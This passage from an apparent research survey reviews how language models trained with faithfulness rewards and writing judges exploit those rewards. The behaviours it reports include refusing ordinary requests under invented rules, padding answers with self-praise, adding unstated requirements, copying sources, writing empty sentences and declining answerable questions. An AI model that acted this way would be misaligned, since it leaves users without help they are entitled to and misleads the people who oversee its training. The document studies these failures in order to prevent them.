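A policy can also reach the right answer through reasoning that its documents do not support. *FaithRL* (2026) calls these cases lucky guesses and contrasts them with sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, perhaps because of an arithmetic error. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces lucky guesses, as it does with judges, and discourages sound reasoning when the answer is wrong. Here faithfulness applies to the reasoning steps as well as the answer.

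VERITAS, from researchers at Amazon, trains a model to search for information, reason about what it finds and then answer. (This is a different *Beyond Correctness* paper from the one that introduced WritingPreferenceBench.) The main reward is 1 for an answer that exactly matches the reference. The model earns up to 0.05 more if a 14-billion-parameter judge, trained on 24,000 labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decides that its reasoning uses the retrieved text properly.

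The next table gives averages over seven sets of questions. Search-R1 is the earlier method that VERITAS builds on.

| Training | Exact-match accuracy | Reasoning faithful to retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, answer reward | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Search-R1, answer and format rewards | 43.6% | 36.3% |
| VERITAS, faithfulness reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| VERITAS, faithfulness reward phased in after one epoch | 44.7% | 69.7% |

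Rewarding faithfulness did not lower average accuracy in either version. Phasing the reward in gave higher accuracy but less faithful reasoning, and weighting it above 0.05 made the policy less accurate. Three further runs of the phased version reached 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5% accuracy, so the gain of about 1.5 points over Search-R1 appears repeatable. The faithfulness figures are less reliable because the judge that measured them also supplied the training reward. That judge agreed with one researcher's labels on 91 of 100 examples.

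The format reward shows that accuracy reveals little about reasoning. It left accuracy almost unchanged but cut faithfulness by 24 points, and the model often searched again without discussing what it had just read.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, reached a similar result with CRAFT. Their policy receives a fixed set of documents, writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, and gives its reasoning and an answer. Programs check the format, the cited documents and the answer. A judge then makes four yes-or-no checks: whether the reasoning follows the plan, uses only the listed documents, is supported by them and leads to the answer.

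Adding the judge's reward improved a 7-billion-parameter policy in all 12 comparisons, across four output formats and three sets of questions. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points and faithfulness by 1.5 to 2.3. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the rewards that programs could check. On MuSiQue, with the full format, those rewards alone raised accuracy from 35.8% to 51.5% and faithfulness from 58.5% to 82.0%. Adding the judge's reward raised them to 53.1% and 83.9%. The judge that supplied this reward also measured faithfulness, though it agreed with human annotators on 93% of checks in a sample of 500 responses.

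In smaller CRAFT models, answer accuracy and judged faithfulness can differ widely. With one format, a 0.5-billion-parameter model got no answers exactly right on any of the three sets, yet the judge rated 84% to 91% of its responses faithful. With another, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 31.9% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, but the judge rated fewer than 1% of its responses faithful.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that when correctness and faithfulness were rewarded equally, the two rewards largely cancelled out and the model learned little. Equal weights can't fully explain this, since CRAFT also used them. More likely, the rewards conflicted because this study defined faithfulness as whether written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, rather than whether a document supports the reasoning.

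VERITAS and CRAFT also used questions for which staying close to the evidence usually led towards the right answer. The questions came from benchmarks built largely on Wikipedia, and CRAFT's inputs included documents that supported the right answer. Neither study tested documents altered to be wrong, where rewarding faithfulness would be most likely to reduce accuracy.

### When to insist on the source

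Ding and colleagues describe faithfulness as critical in fields such as finance and healthcare. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's record should be able to trace every statement to an entry in that record. An extra fact from the model's memory might be true, but the doctor could not check it in the record. If the record is wrong, a faithful summary repeats the error, so someone can trace and correct it, while a summary that silently changed the entry would hide it.

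The judge may also have no way to check the source, for example when the document reports a patient's dose or a company's unpublished accounts. Even for public facts, TRM missed about 70% of incorrect sentences, so its judgment is a weak basis for overruling a source. Faithfulness labels are easier to maintain too, because an annotator needs only the source, while a correctness label may require a web search and can become outdated.

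These arguments are weaker for a search engine that retrieves jokes and satire, since most of its users want a true answer and won't check its sources. TRM's separate scores would let a developer reward faithfulness for medical summaries and correctness for general questions.

An answer can also report the conflict, as some of Pham Van and Tran's do. If a source misprints the Eiffel Tower's opening as 1899, a summary could say, "The source gives 1899, but the tower opened in 1889." RAGTruth's rules would count the second half as a hallucinated span, so HARPO could penalise the summary. To reward such an answer, a judge would have to check the first half against the source and the second against other evidence. TRM gives only one score of each kind per sentence, so the policy would have to put the two claims in separate sentences.

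## How do models exploit a faithfulness reward?

A policy can earn a higher faithfulness reward without getting better at supporting what it writes. It can copy the source, write less, make statements too empty to be wrong, or decline to answer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured all four in models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages supported.

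Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a fact-checking model, takes the passages and one sentence and returns the probability that the passages support the sentence. The sentence counts as supported if that probability is at least 0.5. Unlike a generative judge such as HA-GRM, this checker doesn't write an assessment, so only some of the findings should carry over to such judges.

### Why copying pays

Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words fall inside runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. They call every other sentence authored. If $\rho$ is the share of sentences that are copied, and the checker supports a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and $s_a$ of the authored ones, the reward is

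$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

They sampled answers from the untrained Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. The checker rejected 15.3% of the authored sentences and 4.2% of the copied ones, so $s_a$ is 0.847 and $s_c$ is 0.958. An answer would average 0.847 with no copied sentences, 0.847 + 0.5 × 0.111 = 0.903 with half its sentences copied, and 0.958 with all of them copied. Copying therefore raises the score without making the model's own sentences more reliable.

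The checker is partly right to favor copied text. Human annotators marked errors in 12.2% of the authored sentences in RAGTruth's responses but in only 1.9% of the copied ones, so a generative judge that matched those annotators perfectly would also reward copying.

The incentive to write less should carry over too, and it may be stronger in HARPO, which gives its full faithfulness reward only when HA-GRM flags nothing. Suppose each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported. If the reward were the share of supported sentences, its expected value would be 95% at any length, so a policy would gain only by cutting sentences riskier than the rest. But a ten-sentence summary would be fully supported only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), compared with 90% for a two-sentence summary. Summaries did get shorter in HARPO's faithfulness-only run.

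Whether a generative judge would also reward empty statements and refusals is less certain, because that depends on what the particular judge accepts.

### How each penalty opens another shortcut

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways and tested the resulting models on 948 ASQA questions. In the next table, a word counts as copied if it is part of a five-word sequence that also appears in the passages. An authored sentence counts as empty if the checker would accept it given only the question, and the table reports empty sentences as a share of all supported authored sentences. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the response.

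| Training | Reward | Exact match | Refusals | Copied words | Empty sentences | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 6.1% | 38.8% | 21.5% | 73.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 0.0% | 72.8% | 18.1% | 13.7 |
| GRPO, penalty on drift | 92.3 | 41.8 | 14.7% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 60.0 |
| GRPO, penalties on drift and copying | 92.0 | 20.2 | 64.5% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 36.9 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 1.7% | 53.4% | 16.9% | 55.7 |
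| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 6.1% | 44.9% | 21.5% | 59.7 |

Plain GRPO produced the highest reward and nearly the worst answers. By the end of training, 81.0% of its answers contained no authored sentence, up from 15.4%. If the policy had copied everything but error rates had stayed the same, the reward would have risen only to about 95.8, so the policy must also have learned which sentences were safest.

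After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B reached an even higher reward, 99.8, in a different way. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released.", and its exact match was 0.5. It copied only 4.6% of its words, so a test that measured only copying would not have detected the problem.

The usual defence against this kind of drift is a penalty for moving away from the base model. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty is

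$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the base model's probability of answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the value in these runs, an answer with a reward of 1.0 becomes about 12 times more likely relative to one with a reward of 0.9. With $\beta$ at 0.4, the factor would be only 1.3. A stronger penalty therefore weakens the shortcut, but it weakens everything else the reward teaches by the same factor. Pham and colleagues make this argument from the formula and did not train with other positive values of $\beta$.

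In practice, the penalty on drift kept copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and emptier.

The copying penalty lowers the reward by 0.071 times the share of copied words. The researchers chose this weight so that a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself, based on the gap between the two in the model's own answers to the training questions. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the policy refused 64.5% of the questions. The overall reward was 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of these refusals. Even if every other answer had scored 100%, the refusals would need to average about 88% to produce that reward. Su and colleagues' span detector similarly learned to return empty lists because that was the safest output.

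Refusing is correct when the passages do not contain the answer. Across all the models and datasets in the study, 47.2% of refusals from policies trained with the copying penalty were on questions that the passages answered at least in part, compared with about 15% for the untrained models. In one example, a passage said that California does not tax winnings from its own lottery. When asked for the state's tax rate on lottery winnings, Qwen3.5-4B replied that the passages did not contain the answer, both when trained with the drift penalty alone and when trained with both penalties.

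Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers instead of numerical rewards, also increased copying. It did so even when the two answers in each pair contained almost the same amount of copied text. One likely reason is that the checker also accepts close paraphrases more often than loose ones. It accepted 91.4% of the authored sentences whose wording was closest to the passages and 74.8% of those whose wording was furthest away.

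### Giving credit sentence by sentence

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the advantage. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests: it is not copied, the question alone does not support it, and the passages do. The credit for a sentence that passes depends on $p$, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

$$\phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}.$$

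The credit is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.26 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty. A sentence that the checker barely accepts therefore gets much less credit than one it accepts with a probability near 1.

ASC then compares each sentence with every other sentence sampled for the same question, whichever answer it came from. If $r_s$ is the credit of a sentence, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_s = \frac{r_s - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

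where the mean and standard deviation cover all the sentences in the group. Every token in the sentence gets that advantage.

For example, suppose a policy reads the Eiffel Tower passage and answers the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open, and how long was it meant to last?" The passage supports all three sentences of its first answer. The group has only one other answer, with one supported and one unsupported sentence. The checker gives both credited sentences a probability of 0.9.

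| Answer | Sentence | Result of the tests | Credit | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 as the entrance to a world's fair in Paris." | Copied | 0 | +1.00 | −0.82 |
| First | "The Eiffel Tower opened." | Empty | 0 | +1.00 | −0.82 |
| First | "It was only meant to stand for two decades." | Passes | 0.85 | +1.00 | +1.22 |
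| Second | "Visitors first saw it open in 1889." | Passes | 0.85 | −1.00 | +1.22 |
| Second | "Gustave Eiffel's firm built it." | Unsupported | 0 | −1.00 | −0.82 |

GRPO gives the first answer a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0.5, so it encourages the copied and empty sentences and discourages a good sentence in the second answer. ASC encourages only the two sentences that pass. The formula gives every sentence without credit a negative advantage, as long as at least one sentence in the group earns credit.

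GRPO often makes this mistake on real answers. Pham and colleagues calculated its advantages for answers from the untrained models. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage, GRPO would have encouraged 72.0% of the copied ones, 58.8% of the empty ones and 75.5% of those that pass all three tests.

### Results under held-out evaluators

The researchers trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, three of them not used in training. Gemma-4-31B, a language model that played no part in training, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence. A separate checker, MiniCheck-Flan-T5, counted the supported authored sentences in each answer. These results are therefore more independent than HARPO's.

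The next table gives Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five sets. All training runs included the penalty on drift. The "sentence reward" gives each sentence its own advantage, as ASC does, but bases it only on whether the passages support that sentence.

| Training | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Words per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
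| None | 4.65% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 97.4 | 4.9% |
| GRPO | 3.92% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 83.0 | 23.3% |
| GRPO, penalty on copying | 0.92% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 29.5 | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.09% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 92.1 | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.87% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 108.9 | 0.2% |

The penalty on copying produced the lowest error rate because the policy refused about four questions in five. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC reduced errors while the policy wrote more of its own sentences. The median fall in the error rate was 38%, and the median rise in supported sentences written by the policy was 46%.

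That 46% overstates how much more a reader learns, because some of it is material the model would otherwise have copied. For Qwen3.5-9B, the number of supported authored sentences rose by 40%, but the answers were only 12% longer. On the three question sets with reference answers, the share of key points covered rose from 45.0% to 46.8%, averaged over all four models.

The error rates depend on an unusually low cut-off. Gemma answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the passages supported a sentence, and a sentence counted as an error only if the probability of "Yes" was below 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Pham and colleagues chose this value because it agreed best with human labels on half of RAGTruth's responses, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 81% on the other half. Gemma gave 46% of sentences a "Yes" probability below 0.001, so a more ordinary cut-off could produce much higher error rates, which makes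 the comparison between methods more informative than any single rate.

Human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one than Gemma did. For each of 250 questions from ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, they checked one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from its ASC version. They judged 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC version's, a fall of about a quarter. For the same model and question set, the error rate measured by Gemma fell by 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%.

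ASC did not clearly improve whole answers. Two language models preferred its answers to the untrained models' 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, counting ties as half. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, a difference that chance would produce about one time in eight. But plain faithfulness training, using GRPO with the drift penalty, made answers worse. The same two language models preferred its answers only 43.6% and 43.4% of the time, although its faithfulness reward was higher than ASC's (92.7 against 90.6).

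### What Authored-Sentence Credit leaves open

ASC makes the policy refuse too rarely. It trains the policy to write supported sentences but gives it no incentive to decline when the passages lack the answer. The ASC policy usually answered questions that the untrained model had rightly refused. Gemma generally rated the refusal higher, and ASC won only 32.3% of those comparisons.

None of the three tests checks whether a sentence answers the question. In the lottery example, the ASC policy correctly explained the state and federal tax rules, then added a sentence about how winners can choose to receive a jackpot. That sentence has nothing to do with tax, but it could earn full credit because it is supported, authored and more specific than the question.

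A policy could also get around the copy test by paraphrasing closely or copying just under half of a sentence. Pham and colleagues found little sign of this. In ASC's answers, 9.2% of authored sentences were just below the limit for copying, compared with 11.3% in the untrained models' answers. Near-copies became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations. This could still happen with longer training or a larger model. The researchers ran each competing method only once per model, so the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

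Copying is not always a fault, because a lawyer or doctor may prefer the source's exact words. An ordinary faithfulness reward already encourages a policy to copy them.

### Rewarding an answer that leads to the right fact

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CANOE, a method that doesn't use a faithfulness checker in training. It uses 10,000 questions with known short answers, built from facts in the database Wikidata. GPT-4o wrote each question and a passage to go with it. The policy reads both, reasons in writing, and gives a long answer followed by a short one. For a question about Super Mario's country of origin, the long answer might be "Super Mario originated from Japan" and the short one "Japan".

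A program gives 1 point if the short answer matches the stored answer and 1 point for the right format. To score the long answer, the program replaces the passage with it and asks the policy the question again. The long answer earns 1 point if the policy then gives the correct short answer. *FaithLens* tested its judge's explanations in a similar way, but on a weaker model.

The extra step matters because rewarding short answers alone taught the policy to write almost nothing. When Si, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B that way and asked it to summarise an article about a struggling comedy club, it wrote "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o gave this model's long texts an average quality score of 23.5 out of 100, compared with 64.3 for the untrained model and 79.7 for CANOE.

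The test for long answers gives no reward to a refusal or an empty sentence, because neither contains the required fact. A policy might still supply the fact from memory. To make that harder, half of the training passages contain an altered fact, so an answer from memory would contradict the passage. This also trains the policy to repeat a source's mistakes.

A policy can still exploit the reward by copying, since a long answer that repeated the whole passage would usually earn the point. Si, Zhao and colleagues tried adding a length reward to discourage this but saw no significant difference in task performance, and they do not report how much the policy copied. A policy can also invent details. If the question asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, "It opened in 1889 and was due to come down after ten years" still leads to the right date, even though the second half is invented.

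CANOE did improve scores from MiniCheck-Flan-T5, a checker not used in its training. Averaged over three tasks, the checker found no unsupported statement in 74.6% of CANOE's long texts, up from 66.6% for Llama-3-8B without CANOE's training. Pham and colleagues later found that this checker, too, accepts copied sentences more often than newly written ones, so some of CANOE's gain could come from copying.

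### Training a critic to find one error

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to look for mistakes while the policy learns. The policy writes a short biography from memory, and the critic picks out one claim that is probably wrong. A program called FactScore then checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. This rewards correctness rather than faithfulness to a supplied source, but the same method could work with a source in place of Wikipedia.

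Let $R(c)$ be 1 when fact $c$ is correct and 0 when it is wrong. The method relies on the fact that a biography is entirely correct exactly when $\min_c R(c) = 1$. One check would be enough if the critic always found the minimum, but a real critic sometimes names a correct fact and misses an error.

The next table gives the average number of facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B. FactScore is the share that are correct.

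| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Every fact checked (FactTune-FS) | 20.65 | 5.99 | 0.775 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Critic trained alongside the policy (RLAC) | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Random results from the outside check | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

RLAC scored higher than checking every fact and used 48,000 checks instead of 341,657. With the frozen critic, the policy got a slightly higher FactScore than with RLAC, but only because it stated about a third fewer facts than before training, and correct facts fell along with incorrect ones. Fixing the number of sentences does little to prevent this, because a policy can still write eight sentences and put fewer facts in each.

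Training the critic also makes it harder for the policy to learn how the critic tends to behave. The share of named facts that turned out to be correct rose quickly to about 0.81 with a frozen critic, but slowly to about 0.6 with a trained one. HARPO's judge stays frozen during policy training, so it is vulnerable to the same problem.

RLAC still depends on the outside check. When Wu and colleagues replaced the check's results with random ones, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training. FactScore also supplied both the training signal and the final scores, a weakness HARPO's results share.

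RLAC reduces but does not remove the incentive to leave out facts, since each fact in a biography is another chance to be wrong. Even with the trained critic, the policy's biographies contained 17% fewer facts than before training. A refusal would earn the full reward, because it contains no facts for the critic to challenge.

The next table applies each reward to hypothetical answers to "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" It assumes that every checker is accurate, that RLAC's critic finds any false statement, and that CANOE's policy cannot recall the date. The CANOE column covers only the reward for the long answer.

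| Answer | Share of supported sentences | ASC credit | CANOE | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The year it opened was 1889." | 1 | Up to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A copy of the whole passage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "The Eiffel Tower opened." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "It opened in 1889, and Gustave Eiffel's firm built it." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "It opened in 1889 and was due to come down after ten years." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

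A developer could combine ASC and CANOE on questions with known short answers. CANOE's test would check that the answer is useful, and ASC's would check that the policy has written the answer and supported it. A summary has no known short answer, so the developer would first need to write questions that a good summary should answer.

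## How do models exploit a judge of writing, and does a better judge prevent it?

A judge of stories or essays usually has no source to check them against, so a policy can raise its reward with any feature the judge happens to favour. Known exploits include length, self-praise in the response, and surface features such as extra formatting and disclaimers. Human readers also like some of these features. The Reddit users in LitBench tended to favour longer stories, so a policy that writes longer stories is not necessarily exploiting its judge.

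### Length, self-praise and surface features

In HARPO's writing-only run, the policy's summaries grew longer even though conciseness was one of HA-GRM's criteria. HA-GRM also flagged many more of them as unfaithful.

Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2025, judges its own writing during training. Moonshot's rules forbid a response from opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why the response is good. A separate check looks for responses that claim to have followed an instruction when they have not. To control length, Moonshot sets a maximum number of tokens for each type of task and penalises responses that exceed it.

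Rules like these can create a new bias. Moonshot's rules also discourage disclaimers and hedging, and the company acknowledges that its judge may therefore favour confident answers to questions that call for caution.

### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

A judge that reasons before it gives a score might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the gold-standard judge. It scored responses to many kinds of request from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to give the same scores. They then trained policies on rewards from the small judges, and had GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests. If a policy's reward rises while its gold-standard score falls, the policy is exploiting the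 small judge.

The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned by SFT to output only a score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores, which is called distillation. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the small judge's score and $s$ the gold-standard score. An invalid score earned −1. A judge that was one point off earned 0.99, and one that was three points off earned 0.89. GRPO helped mainly by reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

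Liu and colleagues trained each policy using the average of the judge's possible scores as the reward, weighted by the probability the judge gave each score. If the judge gave a 70% probability to 8 and 30% to 9, the reward would be 8.3. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B this way for up to 1,200 steps.

Most policies trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9. Their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either.

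With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The next table compares these judges with several variants. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means identical scores and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Policies under GPT-OSS-120B |
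|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation then GRPO | 85.94 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation then GRPO | 89.34 | High scores |

Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was a poor guide to how well a judge worked in training. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed most often, but policies trained against it still exploited it. The distilled 4B judge agreed less often, yet policies trained against it got high gold-standard scores.

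### How the policies earned their high scores

Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In every one, the policy refused an ordinary request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added text that assessed the refusal as correct. In the example they print, GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a high score.

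The judge's instructions already warned against manipulation, because policies had used similar tricks in early experiments. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it. The rise in the gold-standard score was therefore also reward hacking, this time of both judges.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-v2.0, where both the judge and the source of the requests were different from those in training. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with a pairwise reasoning judge. The next table compares the two policies with much stronger models.

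| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The pairwise policy learned a related trick, adding requirements that the user had never stated and that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the request, which counted against the other response. The policy also repeatedly praised its own work and tried to make it look as if the response had ended. Pairwise judging did not prevent reward hacking here, although Jia and colleagues claim that Writing-Zero, which they trained with a pairwise judge, resists it. The pairwise policy also took about six times as long to train as one trained with a pointwise judge.

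The Qwen policies did much worse on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. Whether a policy finds an exploit that works on other judges may therefore depend partly on the policy.

These results make high Arena-Hard scores harder to trust. HARPO and CE-RM both report gains on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, and HARPO's judge had also learned from preferences on that benchmark. Nothing suggests that their policies used these tricks, but the scores alone could not rule that out. Reading a sample of the responses would reveal an exploit as obvious as a refusal, but it might not reveal a slight bias towards longer texts.

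### What distillation, longer reasoning and rubrics changed

The judges trained only with GRPO also reasoned before scoring, but the policies trained against them did not earn high scores from the gold-standard judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Liu and colleagues conclude that a small judge needs to learn from the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its scores.

Another possible explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like GPT-OSS-120B also learns its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one would work on the other. The other small judges may have had different weaknesses, and tricks that exploited those would have failed on GPT-OSS-120B. If so, distillation changed which judges the policy could exploit without making exploitation harder. GPT-4.1's judgments suggest that models from the same developer, and perhaps other models too, share some weaknesses.

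Longer reasoning had a similar effect. The researchers distilled three 8B judges from GPT-OSS-120B at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high rewards sooner and showed the worst reward hacking of the three. The medium-effort judge produced higher gold-standard scores, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, but on average they were still lower than those from the high-effort judge. Longer reasoning by the judge therefore raised the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the policies, but the highest of those scores came from exploits, so the increase is not evidence of better writing.

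GPT-OSS-120B wrote a separate rubric, or set of criteria, for each request. These rubrics raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but a trained one's only from 87.82 to 89.72. Policies trained with the rubric-guided judge still earned high rewards but low gold-standard scores.

### What a rubric leaves out

A judge can misapply a rubric, or the rubric itself can omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) separated these problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge marked every criterion as met or not, and the reward was the share of criteria met, weighted by importance.

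One study trained some policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and others with GPT-OSS-120B. Three models that supplied no rewards, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the results. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of these three models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1% of the criteria in each field.

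At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three outside models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science. The better judge therefore greatly reduced exploitation but did not end it.

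HealthBench, an outside test of medical answers, showed the same difference. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, at 0.316.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds of error in similar proportions. For example, a criterion might require a summary to state when the Eiffel Tower opened and how long it was meant to stand.

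| Judge's error | Summary that the judge might wrongly accept | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | Gives only the opening year | 36.0% |
| Treats something unstated as stated | Gives the year and calls the tower a fair's entrance, without saying that it was temporary | 34.6% |
| Accepts something less specific or merely related | Discusses the tower's early history in general | 29.4% |

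More troublingly, the three outside models' preference reversed when the rubric was removed. With the rubric, they preferred medical answers from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those from the untrained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
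| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that depended on avoiding faults or on the judge checking that a claim was true. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. With the weights applied, the first change added about 13.4 points to the score and the second subtracted about 0.2. If the two kinds had counted equally, the score would still have risen by about 6 points. Changing the weights might therefore not be enough without adding criteria for faults that the rubrics omit.

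As training continued, the answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the link with the rubrics is only a correlation. They also trained each policy only once, and the three outside models may share biases. They did not test creative writing, but a story's rubric could easily have the same imbalance, because it is easier to list what a story should contain than every way it could be dull. The later rubrics in RL-XAR partly avoided this imbalance by giving credit for leaving things out.

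The usual way to combine criteria adds to the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that, in a weighted sum, easy criteria can make up for a critical one that the response fails. For example, a rubric for the Eiffel Tower summary might give 4 points for supporting every claim and 2 points each for mentioning the year, the fair and the plan to take the tower down. A summary that mentions all three but invents a builder would earn 6 of the 10 points, the same as a faithful summary that mentions only the year. A developer could require a response to meet all the important criteria before it earns points for any of them, much as HARPO's gate withholds the writing reward from a flagged response.

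### When to stop training

Checking every criterion with three outside models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled ten answers $o$ to each question $x$, and measured how probable those answers were with and without the rubric $C$. The difference, averaged over tokens and answers, is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\big].$$

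If the policy already answers as it would with the rubric in view, $\Delta$ is close to zero. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, $\Delta$ stopped moving towards zero partway through training. In all four main runs, this happened within 100 steps of the peak in the outside models' rubric scores. The training reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so it didn't show that those scores had peaked.

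This measure can show when the policy has stopped improving on the rubric, but it cannot detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, $\Delta$ kept moving towards zero until the end of training, even though outside models judging without the rubric came to prefer the untrained policy.

### Predicting the first exploit

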